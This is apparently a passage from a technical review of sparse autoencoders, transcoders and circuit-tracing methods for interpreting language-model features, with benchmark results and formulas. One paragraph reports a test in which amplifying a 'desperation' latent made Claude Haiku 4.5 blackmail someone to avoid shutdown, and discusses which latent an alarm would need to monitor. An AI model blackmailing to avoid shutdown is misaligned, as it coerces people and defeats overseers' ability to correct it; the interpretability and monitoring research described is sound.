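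A larger dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have the opposite effect because their inner dictionaries are small. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two problems by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 recovered the features almost perfectly. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, making each dictionary's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger one improved several scores over both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin and colleagues do not expect one set of weights to suit every feature.

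### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even good SAEs leave part of the activation unexplained. In the comparison at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK missed 28 percent of the variance and Matryoshka missed 30 percent. Some of this error probably comes from features missing from the dictionary. But earlier work cited by Chanin and colleagues found that not all of the error is a sum of linear directions, so a larger dictionary of the same kind may never capture all of it.

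"Loss recovered," a common score, can make the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct look unimportant. It compares the model's loss with its normal activations, with the SAE's reconstruction in their place, and with zeros in their place.

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

If the loss were 10 with the layer's activations zeroed, 2.8 with the reconstruction and 2.5 normally, the score would be 0.96, even though an increase of 0.3 is substantial for a language model. Zeroing a whole layer's activations does so much damage that almost any reasonable reconstruction scores well. In ablation experiments, researchers often add the reconstruction error back to keep the model's output unchanged, as Chanin and colleagues did. Any mixed features in the error then remain mixed.

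### Separating topic from grammar

Ordinary SAEs treat every token as an independent example, even though neighbouring tokens usually share a topic. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, used this fact to separate slowly changing meaning from details of individual tokens. They reserved the first 20 percent of the latents for high-level features. Those latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can, and the remaining latents account for what is left. The full loss is

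loss = ‖x − x′_high‖² + ‖x − x′_all‖² + α × contrast

For passage i in a batch, let zᵢ be the high-level latents at one token and yᵢ those at the token before it. If s is cosine similarity, the main part of the contrastive term is

contrast = −average over i of log [exp(s(zᵢ, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, yⱼ))]

One term of the loss is small when a token's high-level latents resemble those of the previous token more than those of other passages. A second term makes the same comparison with the two tokens swapped. Without the comparison to other passages, the SAE could make the loss small by giving every text the same high-level latents.

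The tests used layer 8 of Pythia 160M, which has 12 layers numbered from 0, and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Classifiers that used a few latents identified a text's topic and the passage a token came from much more accurately with temporal SAEs than with Matryoshka or BatchTopK SAEs. Temporal SAEs lost little or no accuracy on parts of speech. In Gemma, the temporal SAE explained 75 percent of the variance, compared with 75 and 76 percent for the other two.

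What counts as slow depends on the training setup. In Pythia, comparing each token with a random earlier token instead of its immediate neighbour raised accuracy at identifying the passage by 0.11 but lowered accuracy at identifying parts of speech by 0.10.

The split could help in late layers, where units may carry both the topic and the next token. However, Gemma's layer 12 is near the middle of the model, and Pythia's layer 8 is only at the start of its last third. In the final "motor" layers, a temporal SAE would presumably assign information about the next token to the low-level latents, but its training loss has no term to separate a token's grammar from the model's prediction of what follows.

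### How reliable are the benchmarks?

SAEBench combines eight tests because no one knows a language model's true features. Besides reconstruction and absorption, it measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a written description, and it applies sparse probing to latents instead of neurons. Other tests measure the effects of changing latents. In one, RAVEL, researchers try to make the model name Japan as the country Paris is in while still naming French as the language spoken there.

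Two of the tests are directly relevant to mixing. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a classifier to recognise professions using biased data in which profession and gender always coincide. They then ablate the latents most associated with gender and check whether the classifier improves. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they ablate the latents for one class and check whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. Matryoshka SAEs did very well on both tests at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

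Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found serious faults in both SCR and TPP. When researchers ablate 500 latents, scores fall as the SAE trains, so an untrained SAE looks better than a trained one. Chanin also tested SAEs on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features. There, SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones, even with only ten latents ablated. TPP scores with ten latents ablated had almost no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones.

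This weakens the case that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better in general, and part of the case for rebalancing their losses. It does not affect their advantage on absorption, which Chanin did not audit. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, but even it ranked similar SAEs poorly. Chanin calculated 34 scores for four Matryoshka variants. Only seven distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. The real-model comparisons again used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

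### SAEs against simpler methods

Ranking SAEs against each other does not show whether they are better than simpler tools. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this for concept detection in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by comparing classifiers that use SAE latents with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, trained directly on the model's activations. The SAE classifiers did worse, even in conditions that might have favoured them, such as scarce training data, incorrect labels and test examples unlike the training examples.

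*AxBench* (2025) similarly found that SAE latents were less effective for steering than asking for the concept in the prompt or using difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also got disappointing results on a safety-related detection task and gave SAE research a lower priority.

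Supporters of SAEs have argued that the steering result was due to badly chosen latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure and came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. This suggests that the dictionary already contained useful directions, and that finding them was a large part of the problem. But relying on labelled examples removes some of the SAE's main advantage over other methods. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that steering may succeed without limiting the number of active latents to very few, which raises doubts about how much sparsity helps.

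Bhalla and colleagues improved steering with a modified SAE, called a temporal SAE. Across 30 features, steering with its high-level latents changed a text's meaning and kept the text more coherent than steering with latents from other SAEs. Strong steering with ordinary latents often made the model repeat a token. The study compared temporal SAEs only with other SAEs, so it does not show that they would outperform prompting.

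They also defend SAEs as a way to find patterns nobody thought to label. In a dataset of human preferences that Anthropic collected to train models, their temporal SAE's latents for formal language and quotations were more active in the answers people rejected. They inspected the data and found that rejected answers were often longer, because people preferred short, irrelevant answers to detailed harmful ones. Probes and difference-in-means could have measured this pattern, but only if someone had suspected it first. SAEs therefore have an advantage when a mixed unit's roles are unknown, even if a supervised method would separate those roles better once someone had named them.

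### Interpretable latents from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The random copies have learned nothing about language, so if their SAE latents seem just as interpretable, interpretability alone is not evidence that an SAE has found features the model learned.

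For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents from passages that activated them. It then received passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether the latent was active on those tokens. In many cases, especially in the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. A control gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so the same token had no consistent representation. Its scores were close to chance, which shows that an SAE can fail the test.

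*Towards Monosemanticity* reported a clear difference between trained and random networks, but it used a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also found a difference in their smaller models, and it narrowed as the models grew.

The high scores may reflect structure in the text itself. Words already form a sparse set of inputs, since only one occurs at each position, and a random network may preserve much of that structure. An SAE could then correctly recover a feature such as "this token is 'table'". The descriptions would be accurate, but they would describe the text rather than anything the model had learned. Chanin cites two further reasons for doubt. In one study, SAEs with random features matched trained SAEs on descriptions, sparse probing and causal edits. In another, two SAEs that differed only in their random starting point shared about 30 percent of their features.

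### Results from late layers

In the first-letter study, Chanin and colleagues measured absorption only in layers 0 to 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, and saw no clear trend with depth. Around layer 18, attention copies information about the first letter from the word to the position where the model will answer. After that, ablating a latent at the word has little effect, so the test doesn't work in roughly the last third of the model. The researchers suspect that absorption continues in these layers, and suggest replacing the ablation with a calculation of how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction. This would work at any depth, but would not show that the model uses the contribution.

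Their detection results do extend to the last layer. The clearest letter latents came from SAEs with about 25 to 50 active latents per token in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. The best number varied between letters, but using the same number in every layer could make late-layer latents look worse than they would with a number suited to those layers.

Chanin and colleagues also compared hedging across layers, using SAEs with 8,192 latents, and found that the layer made little difference. Latents in late-layer SAEs therefore do not seem especially prone to this form of mixing.

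Heap and colleagues found a stronger trend in their random-network study. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens in the passages that activated it most. In trained models, the spread increased towards the last layers, while latents from random networks tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. The researchers interpret the increase as a sign of more abstract features. However, a latent that fires on several unrelated words would also have a high spread, as would one that prepares the same next token after many different words. Distinguishing between these explanations would require examining the high-spread latents in the last layers one by one, including their effects on the output.

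## How can what a feature detects be told apart from what it does?

Researchers can measure a latent's trigger and effect separately by collecting the passages that activate it, then amplifying or removing it and recording how the output changes. In Gemma 2, latents in the first half of the model mostly reflect the current token, while many in the last third push the model towards particular next tokens. A latent whose trigger and effect differ is not always an example of kind (b), because one description, such as "the next word is *hair*", may cover both. Kind (c), a role that changes with context, is harder to establish because a latent can perform one operation that affects different tokens in different contexts.

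### Describing a latent by its output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual input-based descriptions of latents with two output-based ones. One method applies the logit lens to the latent's direction and lists the tokens at both ends of the ranking. The other amplifies the latent while the model processes 32 random passages, and lists the tokens whose logits change most on average. This second method takes more compute than the logit lens but also captures effects that pass through later layers. In each case, a language model turned the tokens or passages into a short description.

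The researchers tested every description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average than the other five. For the output test, they amplified the latent while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random latents. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of texts fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

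For SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over its 26 layers, descriptions based on activating passages passed the output test 49 percent of the time, compared with about 56 percent for those based on the unembedding and 55 percent for those based on amplification. Activating passages did better on the input test, and combining all three sources usually gave the best results on both tests. The unembedding method was weakest in early layers and improved with depth.

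Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input-based and unembedding descriptions of 100 latents by hand. The two matched for 41 latents. For 23, the unembedding description was a more general version of the input-based one. For another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13 they had no clear relation. All the descriptions had passed both tests, so the mismatches are less likely to be due to bad descriptions.

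A latent can have a single role even when what it detects and what it does seem mismatched. One latent is active on sentences about business and financial competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Either description alone is misleading, but together they show that the latent's role is to produce "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A latent in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B is a better candidate for kind (b). It responds to mentions of notable places, organisations and events, but promotes tokens about self-reflection and purpose.

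Labels based on activating passages also depend on which passages researchers search. In some Gemma SAEs, up to 29 percent of latents never fired on the text researchers had checked. Prompts written from the output descriptions activated 62 percent of a sample of these "dead" latents on the residual stream, but only 9 percent of those on MLP outputs. Most of the successful prompts contained only one token after the start-of-text marker, so some of these latents may do nothing on ordinary text.

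### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines two scores per latent for this comparison. Both start from a list ℓ of the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the latent's direction.

For the input score, the researchers took 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the latent and picked out the token in each where it was most active. If T is the set of those tokens, the score is the share of them that also appear in the list:

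S_in = |T ∩ ℓ| / |T|

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the latent's activation by ten times that of the most active latent. They then found the token from ℓ that the model ranked highest. With rank r, probability p and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, the score is

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

S_out = P(amplified) − P(normal)

Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is still 0.996 for a token ranked 1,000th. In practice, the output score is close to the rise in probability of the highest-ranked token on the list.

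Two latents from Gemma 2 2B show the difference. Latent 8827 in layer 22 has a token list of words for hair, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced "She saw a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". Latent 9508 in layer 8 has a token list of variants of "primary", an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent with a low output score can therefore still affect the output, as this one does through later layers and on tokens outside its list.

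Arad and colleagues scored 100 latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. In the first half of both models, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, input scores fell to near zero and output scores rose. In the layers between, both scores were low, so the list of tokens is a poor description of both what a latent detects and what it does.

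The input score counts only exact matches between tokens, so the late pattern is not enough to show widespread mixing of kind (b). A latent that fires on whatever word comes before "hair" and promotes "hair" gets an input score of zero, although "the next word is *hair*" describes it completely. A latent that fires on chess notation and promotes "hair" would also score zero. Telling the two apart requires reading the passages that activate them.

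A few latents score highly on both measures, and these are good examples of kind (b). Latent 6820 in layer 18 of 26 fires on "contact", and steering with it makes the model write "lenses". Latent 448 in layer 20 fires on "mission" and produces "statement". "Lenses" and "statement" appear in the two lists, but below variants of the triggering word. Like the neurons that fire after "an" and promote words beginning with a vowel, these latents detect one word and help produce a different one that often follows it.

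### What the output score adds to steering

Steering with each latent from 50 prompts tested whether the output score identifies useful latents. Across all latents, the 20 tokens that followed each prompt contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens. Keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing random latents instead made no significant difference. Among latents from layers 16 to 25 of the smaller model and 24 to 41 of the larger one, the same filter raised the average from about 0.8 to the same 1.1 to 1.4, so the gain did not come only from choosing late layers.

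This test is partly circular because the score and the count use the same list of tokens. AxBench, the steering benchmark on which SAEs had done poorly, is a more independent test. It rates whether a text expresses the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The table gives combined scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, where higher is better.

| Method | Layer 20 of 42 | Layer 31 of 42 |
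|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the original result. But the repeated run without selection did much better than the original, perhaps because it used different instructions. Relative to that run, selection improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31, the late layer. Selection also drops every concept whose latent has too low an output score, so the higher averages cover fewer concepts. The output score helps people avoid latents that cannot steer, but it does not provide a working latent for each concept.

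### Roles in the weights

Both scores need a run of the model or a collection of activating text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead estimated latents' roles from the weights alone. They multiplied each latent's encoder and decoder vectors by four of the model's own matrices:

| Multiplication | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Encoder vector × token embeddings | Which input tokens activate the latent |
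| Decoder vector × unembedding | Which output tokens it promotes |
| Decoder vector × a head's query matrix in the next layer | How it changes what the current position attends to |
| Decoder vector × a head's key matrix in the next layer | How much attention the position attracts from later ones |

For the first two, they counted a latent as tied to particular tokens if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. The cut-off for each property was the median output-side value at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

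By this standard, an average of 24.0 percent of latents in Gemma 2 2B, 25.6 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 20.8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B directly promote a coherent group of output tokens. These shares depend on the cut-off, which was set at the median. Moving it to the 25th percentile raised them to about 50 percent in the Gemma models and 33 percent in Llama, while moving it to the 75th percentile reduced them to 10 and 7 percent. The properties vary continuously, with no natural gap between latents that predict tokens and those that don't.

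The pattern across layers is more reliable, since it hardly changed with the cut-off. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of token-promoting latents rises from close to zero in the first of its 32 layers to more than 50 percent in the last. The share that detects particular input tokens falls with depth and is negligible after the first third of the layers. In the Gemma models, the share of token-promoting latents is high at both ends and lower in the middle. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so an early latent that detects a token can also look as if it promotes that token. Llama is the clearer test because it uses separate matrices.

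Liu and Deng then removed up to 100 of the token-promoting latents per layer, each on the passage that activated it most, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. For comparison, they removed a latent that was active at the same layer and position but was not tied to particular tokens.

| Model and layer | Median logit change, token-promoting latent | Median logit change, comparison latent |
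|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 5 of 42 | 1.36 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 30 | 2.13 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 of 32 | 1.21 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 3.74 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 |

The effect grows towards the end of both models, as expected if late latents act directly on the output. But the gap between the two columns makes the method look better than it is, because the logit was for the token-promoting latent's own top token and the passage was the one that activated that latent most. The two latents' decoder vectors had similar lengths, but their activations could differ greatly.

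The attention estimates reveal roles that no list of tokens would show. Some latents concentrate nearly all of a head's attention on a few other latents. By the researchers' standard, these "query specialists" make up 54 percent of latents in Gemma 2 9B and 10 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing one usually changed the head's attention far more than removing a comparison latent. A latent could therefore promote "green" and also direct attention in the next layer. On average, token-promoting latents are less involved in attention than other latents, but the two groups overlap substantially. In Llama's early layers, by contrast, latents that recognise input tokens can be more involved than the others. Liu and Deng compare only groups of latents and do not test whether any single latent has large effects on both token promotion and attention.

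### Following a latent to the ones it affects

Two latents can respond to the same passages and promote the same tokens but affect the model's answer differently. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give an example in *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic. They studied a model's answer to "What is the color of grass?" using latents from a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's MLP layers and lets each latent contribute to several of them. Latents A and B, in similar middle layers, were both active on the same token of the question. Both responded to contexts involving green and promoted words for green. Suppressing A changed nothing, but suppressing B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red".

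The difference lay in which later latents they affected. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, had measured such connections with virtual weights. Suppose a source latent s writes the vector d_s,ℓ at layer ℓ, and a later target latent t has the encoder vector e_t. Their virtual weight is

V_st = (Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ) · e_t

where the sum covers the layers between them. A large positive weight means that s tends to activate t. The weight is the same in every context, and it describes only the direct path at one token position, not influence through attention.

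Virtual weights have a serious problem. Millions of latents share one residual stream, so many pairs have overlapping vectors by accident. Two latents can have a large virtual weight although they are never active together, in which case the connection does nothing. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active. They called the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

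TWERA_st = (E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]) × V_st

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target latents, and E is the average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation. Suppose a latent for "green" has a virtual weight of 2 to a basketball latent and 0.5 to a latent for colour names. If the green and basketball latents are never active together, their TWERA is 0. If the fraction for the colour latent is 4, its TWERA is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and it moves to the top of the list.

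Ranked this way, latent A's connections led to latents that predict the next digits of a hex code, the notation in which programmers write green as 00FF00. Latent B's connections led to latents for colour names in several languages and to one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that A should matter when the model has to produce a hex code, so Goel and colleagues asked for the hex value of green. When they suppressed A, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Latent A had a narrower role than its description implied, and answering the first question had not involved it.

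To see whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, suppressing only one of them changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model had to rank the candidates by how likely they were to be that one. The score is the correct latent's normalised rank:

(rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random ranking averages 0.5.

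| Information about each latent | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Activating passages | 0.457 |
| Activating passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating passages and downstream latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Activating passages alone gave a score barely better than chance, as expected for groups chosen because their members looked alike. The downstream latents helped more than the promoted tokens, but even with all the information combined, the score was closer to chance than to a perfect ranking. Ten groups are too few to tell how large the improvement is.

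The method may be most useful when a latent's label doesn't show whether the model is discussing something or about to do it. Goel and colleagues examined several latents related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test where an AI assistant can avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Amplifying one of the latents made it blackmail, but amplifying the others did not. That latent's downstream connections suggested acting on desperation, while those of the others suggested describing it. An alarm based on one of the other latents would have detected the topic of desperation instead of the behaviour.

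### When a promoted token is only noise

Ameisen and colleagues found that TWERA can rank a connection highly when the virtual weight is tiny but the two latents are often active together, and that it does not handle inhibition well. Accidental weights are a problem for any method that uses weights alone, including a simple list of promoted tokens.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured how common such accidents are in a one-layer, 256-dimensional transformer. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This does little harm because other contributions outweigh it. Removing the 70 percent of the model's virtual weights that least affected its predictions raised the loss by only about 0.01. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so size was a poor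 guide to which ones mattered.

One latent in this model responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script. Those connections are either harmful or have almost no effect, and the ones that matter have smaller weights, so judging the latent by its largest weights would wrongly make it look like a striking case of kind (b). The largest weights of another latent, for Chinese text, promote sensible tokens. A mismatch between what a latent detects and what its weights promote should therefore be tested with an intervention before it is treated as a finding. This model is far smaller than Gemma or Llama and has no normalisation, so the proportions may not carry over.

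### Does a latent have the same effect every time?

All the methods so far give a latent one list of effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) tests whether a latent's effects are similar enough across contexts for a single list to be accurate. Its method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, removes a latent in up to 64 contexts and compares the resulting changes in the logits. The paper applies this method to ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each with about 65,000 latents, after layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B.

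Let z be the latents' activations in context c, D the SAE's decoder, and F_c the rest of the model, which turns an activation vector into logits. Removing latent j changes the logits by

Δ_j(c) = F_c(D(z without z_j)) − F_c(D(z))

Both terms use the SAE's reconstruction, so its errors do not count as part of the latent's effect. At layer 12, removing the latent always subtracts z_j × d_j, where d_j is the latent's decoder vector, so the direction of the change is the same in every context. Any variation in the direction of Δ must come from the later layers.

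The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity. If the average similarity over all pairs of contexts is close to 1, the latent's effect has a single direction, and one steering vector could reproduce it. They also looked for effects that have several distinct directions and effects that vary within a space of a few dimensions.

They expected the answer to depend on a latent's function, and borrowed two terms from programming. A value-like latent is tied to fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like latent supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word. Five tasks provided examples:

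| Task | What the model has to do | Type | Latents selected (ReLU, TopK, Matryoshka) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal sequence copying | Repeat the word that followed an earlier copy of some random words | Pointer-like | 5, 5, 4 |
| Word content | Give the label that the prompt assigned to certain words | Pointer-like | 25, 9, 14 |
| PrOntoQA | Complete a rule about invented categories | Pointer-like | 78, 22, 20 |
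| Token translation | Translate a word after seeing examples | Mixed | 27, 14, 16 |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Value-like | 12,900, 2,828, 3,654 |

For the first four tasks, the researchers chose latents that were active on at least 90 percent of the examples and across nearly all versions of the prompt. For RAVEL, they searched for latents that can change which country the model names. About 10,600 of the RAVEL latents had measurable effects in at least eight contexts. The next table adds up the results for all three SAEs, and a latent chosen for two tasks counts twice.

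| Pattern of effects | First four tasks | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 3 (1%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| Opposite directions along one line | 0 | 14 (0.1%) |
| Several distinct directions | 0 | 12 (0.1%) |
| A space of a few dimensions | 3 (1%) | 2,032 (19%) |
| Diffuse | 74 (31%) | 2,589 (24%) |
| No pattern established | 159 (67%) | 5,960 (56%) |

Single-direction effects were rare for both types. Value-like latents had more orderly effects, but these usually needed several dimensions to describe. The comparison is uneven because the rule for the first four tasks picks latents that are active regardless of the right answer, which partly selects for varied effects. More than half of the latents in each column fitted no pattern.

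### One operation or several roles?

A latent whose effect varies looks like an example of kind (c), but an operation such as copying has to affect different tokens in different prompts. Suppose removing a latent has these effects on two logits:

| Prompt | Change for "apple" | Change for "car" |
|---|---|---|
| The model should copy "apple" | −2 | 0 |
| The model should copy "car" | 0 | −2 |

In both prompts, the latent raises the logit of the word to be copied by 2. Its effect on the task is therefore constant, and "helps copy a word" describes it fully. The effects appear unrelated when compared across the vocabulary, because the cosine similarity of the two logit changes is zero.

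Removing the latent and measuring how the correct token's logit changes in each prompt would separate the two possibilities. If the logit always falls, the latent probably has one operation. If the latent helps copying in one task and does something unrelated in another, the case for kind (c) is much stronger. Hoang and colleagues ran a similar test on a group of latents. When they removed all nine TopK latents selected for the word-content task, accuracy fell from 100 to 18 percent, compared with 94 percent when they removed randomly chosen latents that were equally active. Because they removed the nine together, this doesn't show what any one of them does. The best candidates for an individual test are latents selected for more than one task, which are fairly common in the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

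The clearest sign of kind (c) in this analysis would be a latent with several distinct directions, each consistent within its own set of contexts. Only 12 of the 10,600 value-like latents had this pattern, and no other latents did. Even in those 12, the directions might reflect different wordings of the prompt. So context-dependent effects are common at layer 12, but there is little evidence that latents switch between a few separate functions.

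Pointer-like latents can also get misleadingly low output scores. The prompt "In my experience," contains nothing to copy or translate, so a latent that does either could score low even if it has an important effect on the output on other prompts. This may partly explain why both scores are low in the middle layers.

Late layers should look different for a simple reason. Thirteen layers follow layer 12, and each can respond to a change differently in different contexts. After the last layer, only the normalisation and the unembedding remain. If s is the normalisation's divisor, removing latent j there changes the logits by roughly

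Δ_j(c) ≈ −(z_j / s) × W_U d_j

The context affects the size of this change but has little effect on its direction, except when the latent acts through the divisor, as latents that regulate confidence do. Removing such a latent rescales all the logits, so the direction of Δ depends on what the model was about to predict, even though the latent's role stays the same.

A latent in the final layer therefore cannot promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next. An SAE there would need a separate latent for each word, which is consistent with the many late latents that promote a single group of tokens. So kind (c) is less likely for latents and neurons at the very end of a model than for those with many layers after them. Late attention heads do not have this limit, because what a head adds depends on the positions it attends to.

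## Does decomposing the computation separate roles better than decomposing activations?

Methods that decompose a model's computation can separate a concept in the text from the later step of producing a word, and can show how one leads to the other. But the evidence comes mainly from case studies, and the main studies do not test whether these methods leave less mixing in late layers than SAEs do. The methods that work most directly on the model's weights have fully decomposed only small models.

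All of these methods respond to the objection that an SAE's training loss measures how well the latents reconstruct an activation vector, regardless of what later layers do with it. Suppose a vector contains a feature of strength 3 that later layers ignore, and a perpendicular feature of strength 1 that determines the next word. If the SAE can activate only one latent, leaving out the first feature gives a squared error of 9 and leaving out the second gives 1, so training favours keeping the feature that later layers ignore.

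It is unclear how often this happens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns that an SAE with some reconstruction error may miss the features that matter most for behaviour. But it found that when only the dictionary size varied, the change in the model's output varied smoothly and predictably with reconstruction error. Reconstruction error is therefore a reasonable guide to the average damage, though it gives little information about which features are missing.

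### Training an SAE on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the reconstruction error with a measure of the effect on the output. They put the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activations, ran the remaining layers, and adjusted the SAE to keep the model's predictions the same:

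loss = KL(predictions with the SAE, normal predictions) + λ Σ |zᵢ|

KL is the measure of difference between probability distributions used earlier for the logit lens. The model's own weights stay fixed.

With this loss, the reconstruction could produce the right prediction by a route through the later layers that the model does not normally use. A second version therefore adds the squared difference, at every later layer, between the normal activations and those with the SAE inserted. The table gives the average number of active latents per token for SAEs that raised GPT-2 Small's loss by similar amounts.

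| Layer (of 12, from 0) | Ordinary SAE | End-to-end SAE | End-to-end SAE that also matches later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74 | 33 | 36 |
| 6 | 69 | 28 | 37 |
| 10 | 163 | 62 | 70 |

Both new versions needed at most about half as many latents as the ordinary SAE. The versions' increases in loss are only loosely matched at layer 10, at 0.122 for the ordinary SAE and 0.131 and 0.144 for the other two, but these differences are too small to explain the gap in latents. A larger dictionary or twice as much training data did not noticeably help the ordinary SAE.

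With the basic end-to-end SAE, this loophole made activations in later layers differ much more from the normal ones, and two SAEs with different random starting points learned quite different latents. Matching the later layers' activations largely fixed both problems. Either version took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as an ordinary SAE.

Using fewer active latents doesn't necessarily make their roles clearer. When Braun and colleagues compared SAEs that degraded the predictions by similar amounts, the version trained to match later layers had more interpretable latents at layers 2 and 6, but not at layer 10. So at the one late layer in the study, the new loss reduced the number of active latents without making them measurably more interpretable. The loss also doesn't prevent mixing of kind (a), because a latent with two unrelated triggers can preserve the predictions as long as its effect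 is right in both cases.

Two related methods change the SAE in other ways. Gradient SAEs take account of how sensitive the model's output is to the activations when they choose which latents to keep active. Jacobian SAEs, which Farnik and colleagues proposed in 2025, aim to simplify the connections between latents. They consist of one SAE on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, trained together with an extra penalty:

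λ Σ |∂z_out / ∂z_in|

Each term measures how much one output latent changes when one input latent changes slightly. The penalty favours dictionaries in which each output latent depends on only a few input latents. Farnik and colleagues found sparser connections in trained models than in copies with random weights. This is encouraging because descriptions of ordinary SAE latents often score about equally well for trained and random models. But the penalty covers only small changes within one MLP layer, and doesn't measure how the rest of the model uses that layer's output.

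### Replacing the MLP layers

A transcoder imitates an MLP layer instead of rebuilding an activation. If x is the residual stream before the MLP and T is the transcoder, the loss is

loss = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced this use of transcoders in 2024. Like an SAE, a transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, but the encoder applies to the MLP's input and the decoder to its output. A latent's encoder vector represents what the latent detects, and its decoder vector represents what the latent contributes. Transcoders suit mixing of kind (b) because one latent can detect the word "an" and contribute the feature "the next word begins with a vowel", without the loss pushing the two vectors to represent the same thing.

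Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write to several MLP layers. Its estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a_k, summed over layers k ≤ ℓ

Here a_k contains the activations of the latents that read the stream at layer k, and W_dec(k→ℓ) contains the vectors they write at layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. If successive MLP layers amplify the same feature, one cross-layer latent can describe all of them, whereas separate transcoders would need one latent per layer.

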